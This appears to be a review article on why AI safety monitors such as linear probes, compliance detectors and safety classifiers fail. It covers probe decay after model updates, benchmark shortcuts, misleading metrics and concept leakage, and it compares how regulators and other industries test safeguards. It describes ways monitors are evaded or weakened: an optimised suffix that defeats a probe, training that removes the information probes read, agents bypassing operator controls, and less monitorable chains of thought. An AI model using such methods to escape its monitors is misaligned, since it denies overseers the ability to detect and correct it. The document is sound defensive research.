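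The improved answers weren't always good. The harmlessness training seldom produced explicit refusals. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many other answers were broken text. The AUROCs in the table come from labelled answers in an existing dataset, not from the trained models' own outputs, so they don't measure how well a fresh probe would catch the remaining harmful answers. On MASK, the honesty benchmark, fresh probes had an AUROC of only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards.

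Deliberate training can also weaken monitors, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a monitor still works on a model that somebody else has retrained.

### Probes on a model still in training

A probe can fail even when nobody uses it as a training signal. Dingeto reported in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026) that probes fitted to a model partway through training decayed to near chance within 1,500 further steps in all three runs. Most of the fine-tuning studies, which started from finished models, found much smaller declines.

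The activations still contained the information. Dingeto realigned them without labels, much as Duan did after fine-tuning, using about 7,000 pairs and an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). This restored the probes' normal performance in all nine cases tested, including transfers between separately trained copies.

A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Rotations preserve length, so they can't undo stretching. If training doubles the second entry of $(3, 2)$ to give $(3, 4)$, the vector's length grows from about 3.6 to 5, and no rotation can restore the original. Recovering nearly all of the lost accuracy required changes other than rotation along 16 to 64 directions. Dingeto broke down only three cases this way, and two compared separately trained copies, so the figure for continued training comes from one model.

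The models were small, and 1,500 training steps may affect a large model quite differently. Still, developers who monitor a model during training can't rely on a probe fitted at the start. Dingeto recommends an explicit procedure for recalibrating it.

### When a new probe fails too

Recalibration works only if the new activations still contain the information. Dingeto also found a case in which the information was apparently lost. The experiment used a system that describes an activation in words and then reconstructs the activation from the description. When Dingeto trained the host model to make its activations resemble their reconstructions, probes could no longer recover specific facts about the text. Newly trained probes also failed at every training strength tested, even though the host's perplexity was unchanged.

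The reconstruction leaves out some of the information in the activation, and training then removes that information from the activation. Suppose two texts produce the activations $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and both reconstructions are $(3, 0)$. Once training has moved both activations to $(3, 0)$, no probe or map can use them to tell the texts apart. Perplexity can stay the same if the model didn't need the lost information to predict the next word. Dingeto concludes that the information was gone, but the probes were linear, so some of it may have survived in a form they couldn't detect.

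Ordinary training can also make information harder to read. Dingeto added small classifiers to Pythia-160M during training, which pushed the model to encode which of 64 common words had appeared recently. Newly trained probes then detected those words with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in a control model. After Dingeto removed the classifiers and continued ordinary training, the AUROC of newly trained probes fell to between 0.83 and 0.85 within 250 steps, and to about 0.80 after 2,000. Using the classifiers on every tenth step instead kept it at 0.85 to 0.90.

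This erosion may be limited to information the model kept only because the classifiers required it. Words the classifiers had never covered stayed about as detectable as before, and a concept the model uses in its own answers might persist too. But the main model's benchmark scores would barely reflect the loss, because keeping the 64 words readable raised perplexity by only about 1%, a difference Dingeto couldn't distinguish from zero.

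## Audits of the detectors' own benchmarks

Retesting a detector after every update would catch most of the failures described so far, but only if the test measures the detector's intended task. Many test sets contain shortcuts, such as a telltale word or a lopsided mix of labels. One way to audit a test is to run a much simpler method on it and see how well it scores.

### Compliance tests that a word count can pass

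A compliance detector takes a written rule and a description of a case, and predicts whether the case breaks the rule. Suppose the rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company keeps it for 400. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* that a deployed detector correctly flags this case, but still flags it after the researchers delete the rule or replace it with an unrelated one.

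A benchmark won't reveal this problem if the case descriptions give the answer away. To check for that, the researchers used a bag-of-words classifier, which sees only how often each word occurs in a text and learns a weight for each word. In most of the tests it read the case but not the rule, so it couldn't know what the rule allowed. They compared its AUROC with that of a linear probe on seven public compliance benchmarks:

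| Benchmark | Word count | Probe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 | Degenerate |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 | Degenerate |
| SafePyramid | 0.90 or more | 0.871 | Degenerate |
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 | Degenerate |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 | Borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 | Clean |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 | Clean |

A benchmark is "degenerate" if the word count scores high and the probe doesn't clearly beat it. Four of the seven compliance benchmarks were degenerate, as were two of the seven safety benchmarks, which test for harmful text and contain no rule. A high word-count score doesn't prove that the probe relies on vocabulary, but it means the benchmark can't distinguish a probe that applies the rule from one that detects the wording usually used to describe violations.

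The shortcut is sometimes in the rule text rather than the case description. On SafePyramid, the word count scored 0.90 or more from the rule text alone and exactly 0.500 from the conversation alone, so a detector could do well there without reading the conversation. Human experts labelled AIReg-Bench, but the style of its documents still reveals the labels. The word count scored lowest on IFEval, where a program checks whether a response followed its instructions.

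Two of the four failures are open to challenge. On DynaBench, the word count learned from other parts of the test set. When the researchers trained it on the official training set instead, it did little better than chance, so a detector trained there probably couldn't have learned the shortcut. On OmniCompliance, the probe beat the word count by 0.056 but failed a stricter standard that Sadhu and colleagues had set in advance. It had to beat the best of several trivial baselines in at least 12 of 20 regulatory domains, and it did so in 11. The strongest baseline, a direction fitted to positive and negative film reviews, had an average AUROC of 0.914, which suggests that many of the violations sound negative.

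The usual chance baseline of 0.5 can also be too low. When the researchers searched for the best layer for random directions in the same way as for the probe, those directions reached 0.714 on OmniCompliance.

### Crossing rules with cases

Deleting the rule barely changed the probe's score on OmniCompliance (0.952 with the rule and 0.955 without it). This doesn't show that the probe is unable to use a rule, because on a degenerate benchmark it loses nothing by ignoring one. Sadhu and colleagues therefore built a benchmark in which neither the rule nor the case gives the answer on its own. It has 200 sets of four items, each pairing two rules with two cases. In one set, a bank may apply lighter checks to dormant accounts below a certain balance:

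| | Retail account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: retail $1,000, institutional $5,000 | Violation | Compliant |
| Limits: retail $5,000, institutional $1,000 | Compliant | Violation |

A detector that ignores the rule gives each case the same answer under both rules, so it always gets exactly two of the four items right and never all four. Coin flips would get all four right in one set out of 16, or 6.25%.

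The original probe had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.54 on three models and got all four items right in 0% to 3.5% of sets. The best probe trained on the new benchmark had an AUROC of 0.670 and got all four right in 11% of sets. An 8-billion-parameter language model scored 0.507 when it had to answer in a single token. When it could reason step by step before answering, it scored 0.849 and got about three-quarters of a sample of 40 sets completely right, so the items are solvable. The reasoning run also used more computation, so this comparison doesn't show that reasoning is necessary.

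Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, two widely used safety classifiers, also scored near chance, but the test requires applying a custom rule, and they have no input for one. Latent Policy Guard does, so its result is more informative. It cited the position of the relevant rule correctly 91% to 95% of the time, but when the researchers replaced that rule with one that permitted the conduct, it changed its verdict in only 7.1% of the 182 cases it had flagged. The items all require comparing a number with a limit, which may be hard for a small model, so a guard that fails here could still apply simpler rules correctly.

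### A perfect score that depended on one tag

A single-author forum report describes a probe meant to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored. The probe's AUROC was 1.00, but it fell to 0.50 when the author removed one tag from the prompt. Removing a random stretch of text of the same length made little difference. The author concludes that the probe was tracking the prompt's text and not an internal belief.

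The probe may well have been reading the tag rather than a belief, but removing the tag doesn't prove it. The tag also let the model infer that it was being monitored. Without it, the model had no reason to form different beliefs in the two conditions, so even a perfect belief detector would have fallen to chance. A better test would give the same information in different words, or keep the tag and add a sentence that cancels its meaning. A probe that reads the tag would fail both versions, while one that reads a belief should pass both.

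### The score for always answering "unsafe"

Some metrics reward a detector that doesn't look at its input at all. R-Judge gives a language model records of what AI agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe. Its main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged records that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

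Suppose a share $b$ of the records is unsafe and a detector flags all of them. Its recall is 1, because it misses nothing. Its precision is $b$, because that is the share of unsafe records among everything it flags. Therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, so a program that always prints "unsafe" scores $1.054/1.527 = 0.690$. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on 21 language models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. Five scored below 0.690, although all five could tell unsafe records from harmless ones to some degree.

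F1 can also give nearly equal scores to a useful monitor and a useless one. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records, while Llama-3.1-8B cleared 4%. The published rates imply that o3-mini caught about 55% of the unsafe records and that Llama flagged nearly all of them. Both have an F1 of about 0.70. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on unsafe and harmless records, is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama. A monitor that gives every record the same label scores 0.5 on this measure, whatever the mix of records.

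F1 depends heavily on the share of unsafe records. Always answering "unsafe" would score 0.95 if 90% of the records were unsafe, but only 0.02 if 1% were. An F1 of 0.8 therefore means little without the base rate and the score a constant answer would get.

### Concept units that carry other information

Some networks have labelled detectors built into them. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-readable concepts, such as "bone spurs", and then predicts the final answer, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), such networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones. They are also meant to let a doctor read the concepts and correct a wrong one, which ordinary networks don't allow.

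This only works if the "bone spurs" unit carries information about bone spurs and nothing else. When it carries other information that helps with the task, researchers call it concept leakage. In terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity tells you about another, the unit's output $\hat{C}$ leaks if

$$I(\hat{C}; Y) > I(C; Y),$$

where $C$ is the true value of the concept and $Y$ is the answer to the task.

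In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They trained two units, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contained no 4s or 5s. They then froze the units and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the units' outputs. Since neither concept was present in the data, the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

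The units weren't trained on the odd-or-even task, so they hadn't learned to encode its answer in their outputs. The leak comes from small differences between those outputs. For example, a 9 might get 0.003 for "is a 4" because it looks a little like a 4, while a 0 might get 0.0001. Both count as "no", but the exact numbers carry information about the digit's shape.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent yes-or-no concepts. The task was to say whether at least two were true, but the model had units for only two of them. If those two match, they determine the answer. If they differ, which happens half the time, the answer depends on the missing concept. A random positive and a random negative example therefore both fall into the undecided group a quarter of the time. Guessing ranks half of those pairs correctly, so the best possible AUROC from those two concepts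 alone is $1 - 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875$. The model scored 0.999. Each unit also predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, where a unit with no information about that concept would have scored 0.5.

The high benchmark score was evidence of failure here. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by subtracting the best accuracy that the true concepts allow from the model's accuracy. This measure cannot detect leakage when the list of concepts is complete, because the true concepts then allow 100% accuracy, which no model can exceed. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave their model all three units, each unit still predicted the other two concepts with an AUROC above 0.6.

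More recent tests examine the units themselves. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly affect performance. Its test starts with the concepts least related to the task, adds the others one by one, and checks at each step whether the predicted concepts give better accuracy than the true ones. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues propose a mutual-information measure of leakage in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), but they validated it mainly on synthetic data.

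A low score on a leakage test can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs as the extra information a predicted concept carries about the answer, compared with the true concept. Three designs scored between 0.05 and 0.11, and the fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002. ECBM's units leaked almost nothing because the model predicts its answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so correcting a concept might not change the answer.

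One remedy is to round each unit's output to 0 or 1, which discards the small differences. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy down to about 50% on tasks where the concepts were useless by design. Rounding is only a partial remedy, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random rounded concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about the input.

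Removing all leakage may not be desirable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model with no leakage has to give up accuracy. In this view, a better test is whether the final answers improve when the correct concepts replace the predicted ones. Leakage can cause this replacement to make the answers worse, because it overwrites information the model was using, but the paper argues that suitable training prevents this. The test is reasonable for users who want accurate answers and working corrections, but an auditor who wants to use the "bone spurs" unit as a detector on its own still needs to test whether it responds to bone spurs.

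### Detecting, steering and being needed

Researchers often say that a direction in a model's activations "represents" refusal or truth. This can mean any of three things, each of which requires a different test: that the direction detects the property, that pushing activations along it changes the model's behaviour, or that the model cannot produce the behaviour without it.

Take the harmful prompt from the rotation example, with activation $h = (3, 1)$, and a probe that reads the direction $d = (1, 0)$. Detection only requires the score $h \cdot d = 3$ to be higher for harmful prompts than for benign ones. A steering test adds a multiple of the direction, $h + \alpha d$. With $\alpha = 2$, the benign activation $(1, -3)$ becomes $(3, -3)$, and the experimenter checks whether the model now refuses the benign prompt. An ablation test removes the direction,

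$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d,$$

which turns $(3, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$, and the experimenter checks whether the model stops refusing the harmful prompt.

Both tests of behaviour can mislead. A large enough push along a direction may change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Ablation may have no effect because later layers compensate, as in the self-repair experiments, or it may have an effect simply because removing anything does damage. Experimenters therefore need to remove random directions for comparison. In the monitoring-probe study, removing a refusal direction cut refusals from 79% to 47%, while removing a random direction changed the rate by only 2 points.

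A direction that detects a property may or may not affect the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the direction of a truth probe changed the model's response to 18.1% of statements, so the model was using it to some extent. Removing the 16 sparse autoencoder features that pointed most nearly along the probe's direction changed 6.8% of responses. Removing another 16, chosen partly by how strongly the output responded to them, changed 12.1%, and removing 16 random features changed 0.7%. A feature's similarity to the probe was therefore a poor guide to its effect on the responses.

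*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found a wider gap between a probe's accuracy and its causal effect in Minerva-7B, a small language model. The probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy, but removing its direction did not restore the correct answer in any of the 25 prompts where the model was suppressing it. Removing a direction tied to the false answer restored the correct answer in 11 of them.

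Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, probes could barely read the count from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but altering those parts changed the answer. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from the same positions, but altering them had little effect.

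Another forum post, also by a single researcher, compared all three tests for refusal and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researcher found a direction for each behaviour in two ways, by subtracting average activations and by logistic regression. Removing either refusal direction reduced refusals in Llama-3. In Gemma-2, removing the regression direction reduced refusals, but removing the subtraction direction increased them by 3 points. For sycophancy in Llama-3, only removing the subtraction direction worked. In Mistral, neither worked reliably. The researcher reports that every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91 but also lists one Mistral direction at 0.49, so the claim that all of them detect and steer is doubtful. The mixed ablation results still fit the pattern in the other studies.

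### When a monitor need only predict

A monitor that only raises alarms needs to predict dangerous behaviour, whether or not the model uses the direction the monitor reads. Similarly, a barometer is useful because it predicts storms, even though holding its needle still wouldn't stop one. An ablation test that finds no effect is therefore no reason to reject the monitor.

This is correct for a read-only monitor as long as the link between its signal and the danger holds wherever people use it. That link breaks for the compliance detectors, which predict well while descriptions of violations sound alike but fail when someone changes the rule. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that never answered rivals truthfully. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies failed on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both identified the truth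 perfectly. Small pushes along the second probe's direction did not change the model's answers, so a probe can predict perfectly without any demonstrated causal role. The second probe is a credible monitor because it worked in both settings.

For monitors of this kind, Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, proposes four checks. They test whether an internal signal is useful, not whether the model relies on it:

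1. Does the model's ordinary output already give the answer?
2. Would a classifier that reads only the input do as well?
3. Does the signal remain when the prompt doesn't ask the model for a verdict?
4. Does the monitor work with the attack rate, review budget and costs of its intended use?

One of Erramilli's experiments shows why a perfect AUROC doesn't settle the fourth point. An assistant received requests to read, delete or otherwise handle files, and half of them exceeded the user's permission. The system could block 10% of requests and send another 10% to a reviewer, so it had to let many violations through. A probe separated permitted from forbidden requests perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its score didn't reflect how much harm each violation would do, and the average loss was 3.334. Multiplying the score by the severity of the request lowered AUROC to 0.954 and the loss to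 2.155, because forbidden deletions now ranked above forbidden reads.

The first check would have made the probe unnecessary in this task. Multiplying the model's own output scores by severity gave a loss of 1.744, almost equal to the 1.740 of a system that knew the correct labels. (Erramilli added this comparison after seeing the original results.)

In a second task, monitors looked for backdoors in submitted code, and the system could audit 2% of submissions. Each simulated batch contained about 15 backdoors. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B missed an average of 2.7 when the prompt contained only the problem and the code, and 3.9 when the prompt also asked for a verdict. A probe on Qwen3.5-9B missed 6.6 without the request for a verdict and 2.0 with it, so a test result for one model was not a safe basis for choosing a monitor for another, even within the same model family. AUROC ranked two other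 monitors on Qwen3.5-9B in the wrong order. A simple prompted monitor had a slightly higher AUROC than a classifier that read only the text (0.876 and 0.868), but it missed 12.2 backdoors compared with the classifier's 9.1.

A monitor that predicts well on fixed test cases can still fail against an attacker who optimises text against it. Sadhu and colleagues used their probe to choose the best of several responses, which raised the share that followed instructions by 5.2 points over random choice. A suffix crafted using access to the model's internals removed that gain. Passing an ablation test wouldn't have ruled out such an attack, so a developer who expects attackers has to test against them directly.

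The barometer argument does not apply when a system acts on the direction itself, for example by subtracting it to suppress deception. The developer then relies on a causal effect and must measure it. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) tested a system that needed both a detector and an effective intervention. On unfamiliar data the detector's readings reversed, and the intervention was too weak to bring out the intended behaviour even at a location known to affect it. Either fault alone would have made the system fail.

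## What regulators and developers test in practice

Researchers ran nearly all the tests described so far. Law, voluntary guidance and a developer's own rules determine which of these tests the developer repeats before a release.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a Safety and Security chapter for the most advanced models, which could pose risks such as helping people make biological weapons. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies meet their binding duties under the EU AI Act. NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft guide to benchmarking, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and opened it for comment in January 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed on July 6, 2026, requires the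 largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says it is the only US AI law that requires third-party audits.

| | Tests of the whole model | Tests of named safeguards | New tests after an update | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes | Yes, if the safety argument relies on them | If the update undermines the safety argument | Activations and gradients, "as appropriate" |
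| NIST draft | Yes, but voluntary | Not its focus | No duty | No right of access |
| Illinois act | As the developer's framework provides | As the developer's framework provides | As the developer's framework provides | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit |

### Safeguards under the EU code

Developers who sign the European Commission's code have to evaluate what a model can do and what it tends to do, using methods such as question sets, benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They also have to test their safeguards, including filters and monitors, and they test a safeguard more thoroughly the more they rely on it to argue that the model is safe enough. For example, a developer who argues that a model's knowledge of pathogens is acceptable because a probe blocks dangerous requests has to test the probe, including against attackers, but wouldn't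 have to if they argued that the model lacked the knowledge.

The code doesn't specify a minimum detection rate or a metric, so a developer could report a probe's AUROC and omit its miss rate at the threshold in use. Developers do have to compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks from the model at its full capability. This measures the safeguards' combined effect, so a broken one could go unnoticed if the others make up for it.

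Under the code, a new model doesn't need an independent external evaluation if the developer can class it as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. This is a reasonable use of benchmarks, because a less capable model is usually less dangerous, but capability scores don't measure safeguards. Under a separate condition, the developer must know of no difference, in safeguards or anything else, that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount. A developer who moves a frozen probe to a new model without retesting it knows of no such difference, but after the experiments on frozen probes, a regulator could fairly argue that the damage was foreseeable.

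The rule on updates has a similar gap. A developer has to repeat the full assessment before releasing a change that materially undermines the model's safety argument. The code lists further training as a possible trigger. But this duty applies only when the developer has reasonable grounds to think the argument no longer holds. The Mistral probe missed nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts after an update, and a developer watching only the benchmark scores would have had no reason to suspect the failure.

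Developers can close this gap themselves, because they also have to list the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would fail and update their report if one occurs. If a developer listed "any change to the weights beneath a frozen monitor", every such change would trigger a reassessment.

Under the code, evaluators should get, as appropriate, a model's activations and gradients and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code describes 20 business days as an appropriate amount of time for most evaluations. External evaluators are entitled to the same, subject to security rules. With that access, they could run the structural tests that the separation theorem makes necessary. However, "appropriate" means only suitable and necessary for the purpose, so developers and evaluators may disagree about when a test requires activations.

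### Certifying high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. These rules don't apply yet. When they do, developers will have to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand, and repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. The metrics could include a monitor's error rates, but the Act doesn't require that.

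Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, tried out certification on a program that recognises emotions in faces for an interactive art installation. They assessed reliability and fairness, two of the six areas in a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Testing revealed problems that a review of the documents alone could have missed, and after improvements the program met the criteria. Meeting them didn't establish legal compliance, because the European standards needed to demonstrate it were incomplete. Companies can already get a certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but it certifies how an organisation manages AI and doesn't assess any particular model.

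### Guidance on benchmarks and incidents

NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". Researchers at Princeton University, commenting on a NIST draft, quote its statement that the draft focuses on measuring model capabilities, although many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. They urge NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective. In August 2026, NIST released another draft, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a method for organisations to design their own assessments. An organisation could use this method to test a monitor if it chose to.

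Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes safeguard testing, even automated tests of refusals. A developer could therefore follow both the network's guidance and NIST's draft without testing any of its monitors.

Recent American guidance on laboratory accidents pays more attention to individual safeguards. On October 16, 2026, NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that bypass their operators' controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) identifies the main audience as organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should red-team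 their monitors with humans and AI systems. Before restarting agents after an incident, they should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. An ordinary model update isn't an incident, so it wouldn't trigger this check.

### Audits in Illinois

In Illinois, developers largely decide what to test. The main duties in the Illinois General Assembly's act fall on companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework describing, among other things, how they apply safeguards, how they review the safeguards' adequacy before deployment, and how they use third parties to assess them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) traces much of the act to earlier laws in California and New York, neither of which requires annual independent audits.

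The auditor checks whether the company has complied with these provisions, including the requirement to follow its own framework. If a company promises to retest every monitor at its working threshold after each update, the auditor must look for the results, but a yearly meeting might be enough to pass if the company promises only to review its safeguards regularly. Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company can make them read on its premises and can limit their note-taking. The audit provisions don't mention activations or give auditors a right to run their own tests.

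The company also decides when it has changed a model enough to need a new transparency report. It can publish this report as part of a system card, the document developers commonly release with a new model. The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments and their results, but it doesn't have to give any safeguard's error rates.

### How other industries test protective parts

In industries with older safety rules, engineers test a protective part separately from the machine it protects. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles.

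A chemical plant may have a valve that should close when the pressure gets too high. The valve stays open in normal operation, so one that has rusted open looks the same as a working one, and the plant can run normally for years. ISO 26262 calls such a hidden defect a latent fault. It does no harm alone, but it leaves the system unprotected when a second fault occurs. Similarly, a maths benchmark won't reveal that a filter no longer blocks anything, because the benchmark contains nothing for it to block.

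Engineers find these faults in two ways. Automatic self-tests run during operation, and the share of dangerous failures they detect is called the diagnostic coverage, $DC$. To find the rest, engineers carry out a proof test at regular intervals, for example by triggering the valve and checking that it closes. If dangerous failures occur at a rate $\lambda$ per year and the proof tests are $T$ years apart, the average probability that the valve fails when needed is about

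$$P \approx \frac{\lambda\,(1-DC)\,T}{2}.$$

The formula divides by 2 because an undetected failure starts, on average, halfway between two tests. Suppose the valve fails dangerously at a rate of 0.02 per year and self-tests detect 60% of those failures. With a proof test every year, $P$ is $0.02 \times 0.4 \times 1/2 = 0.004$, or one failure in 250 emergencies. With a test every five years, $P$ is 0.02, or one in 50. Level 2 of the four safety levels in IEC 61508 requires a value below 0.01 for rarely used functions, so only the yearly test would meet that limit. The formula doesn't include the plant's production record, just as the formula for a benchmark doesn't include the probe's score.

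The same methods could work for an AI monitor. For a self-test, a developer could send a new prompt, known to be harmful, through the live system every hour and check for an alarm. At the Mistral probe's detection rates, about 18 of the 24 daily prompts would have raised an alarm before the update and about nine afterwards, so operators could have noticed the drop within a few days. For a proof test, the developer would run the full labelled test set on the current host at the threshold in use.

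Valves rust over time, so it makes sense to test them on a schedule. A frozen probe fails because something around it changes, not because it wears out, so developers need to test it after every update to its host model, and also from time to time in case the traffic has changed. IEC 61508 takes a similar approach to software. Engineers must analyse how a change could affect safety before they make it, and verify the affected parts again afterwards. The comparison with valves also leaves out attackers, who search for prompts that a monitor misses.

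### What developers publish

In their earlier post on reusing activations, Cunningham and colleagues trained detectors for requests about biological weapons on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. A probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, probably because a dangerous passage gets lost in a long text. A better version scored each token, kept a running average and used its highest value:

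$$\text{EMA}_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,\text{EMA}_{t-1},$$

where $s_t$ is the score of token $t$. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 in a row score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The plain average is 0.067, which looks harmless, while the running average climbs to almost 0.9. This probe performed at about the level of a separate classifier 2% of the host's size.

The researchers compared the detectors by weighted AUROC rather than by detection rate at a single false-alarm rate, which they considered too noisy. That is sensible for research, but certifying a deployed probe requires the detection rate at its working threshold, measured on enough prompts to be reliable. The attack prompts came from people who were targeting other Claude models and didn't know about these detectors, so the results may overstate how well the probes would resist a direct attack. The experiments also didn't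 test a trained probe on an updated version of its host model.

Anthropic's later paper on Constitutional Classifiers++ came closer to measuring how a system performs in use. It reported that the system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a shadow deployment, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of that traffic. The figure doesn't show how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

Kramár and colleagues' Google DeepMind paper on probes for Gemini focuses on changes in user inputs. They found that probes trained on short inputs struggled with long ones, and they tested new designs on long inputs, conversations with several turns, and attacks adapted to the probe. Those tests matter for a deployed monitor, but updates to the model it monitors are a separate risk. Most evidence about such updates comes from outside researchers such as Duan and Shire and Kim, who used much smaller open-weight models.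 Developers may run similar tests in private, but customers and regulators can't rely on results they haven't seen.

OpenAI disclosed a different monitoring problem in September 2026, when it said that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and some monitors read it for signs of dangerous plans. GPT-6 Astra also set benchmark records. It scored 62.7% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, up from a best score of 0.5% in March. Nobody could have learned from these scores that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor, though the improvement in scores need not have caused that change. The European Commission's code lists a less legible chain of thought among the changes developers should report, because it affects how well safeguards work.

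### Certifying outcomes or certifying parts

Some researchers think regulators should certify that a system fails no more often than a set limit and let the developer choose its parts, as in the statistical scheme that Levy and Perl propose. The best argument for this is that the public needs protection from harm, whichever parts provide it. If a law required linear probes, developers would have to keep them even after someone invented a better monitor. Testers also don't need a company's secrets, and they can repeat the test against the same limit after an update to check whether the certificate still holds. The EU code partly reflects this reasoning, since it recognises alternative safety methods that achieve the same or better results more efficiently.

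Levy and Perl do not defend ordinary benchmarks, and they cite a study in which small changes in wording made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. On small collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, their own method took less than 16 minutes to give estimates within 1% of the exact answer, which took hours to calculate.

Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. But aviation rules support the other side at least as well, because regulators don't certify an aircraft only by counting how often it fails in tests. As Levy and Perl describe the rules, engineers analyse every function of the aircraft and assign each its own acceptable failure rate. DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, also requires a traceable record of the software's development.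 Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours anyway.

Supporters of outcome tests can answer many of the objections by choosing the outcome carefully. A test that counts how many harmful requests get a harmful answer will immediately reveal a broken refusal mechanism. If the test also counts an alarm to a human reviewer as an outcome, it covers read-only monitors. A test like this would have detected the Mistral failure.

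Testing the whole system works less well when safeguards back each other up. Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful requests and a filter lets through 10% of those answers, so users receive a harmful answer to 0.5% of such requests. The regulator's limit is 10%. If the filter then stops working, the rate rises to 5% and the system still passes. Then someone publishes a jailbreak that makes the model answer 40% of harmful requests. A working filter would have held the rate to 4%, assuming it caught these answers as well as it caught the others, but without one the rate is 40%. Only a separate test of the filter would have found this latent fault.

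Developers can instead write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. One step might be that a probe on version 0.1 of the host model flags at least 70% of harmful prompts with at most 1% false alarms. The developer would attach the test results and state what would invalidate them, such as a new version of the host model. When version 0.2 arrives, anyone reading the case can see that the results no longer support this step, even if the benchmark scores are unchanged.

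Kasneci and Kasneci make a good argument for this approach. In their view, the most serious hidden failures both cause errors and make them harder to notice and correct. A count of harmful outcomes can stay low for some time after a monitor or human review stops working. They want safety cases to include measurements taken over time in realistic workflows, because a system can pass a test and deteriorate later.

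Critics worry that safety cases become paperwork, as happened with the British Nimrod aircraft. After a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. A developer already convinced that its model is safe could make the same mistake. Good evidence for each part also doesn't prove that the parts work together. A safety case for Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car, for example, would need a test of the driver and the emergency brake together.

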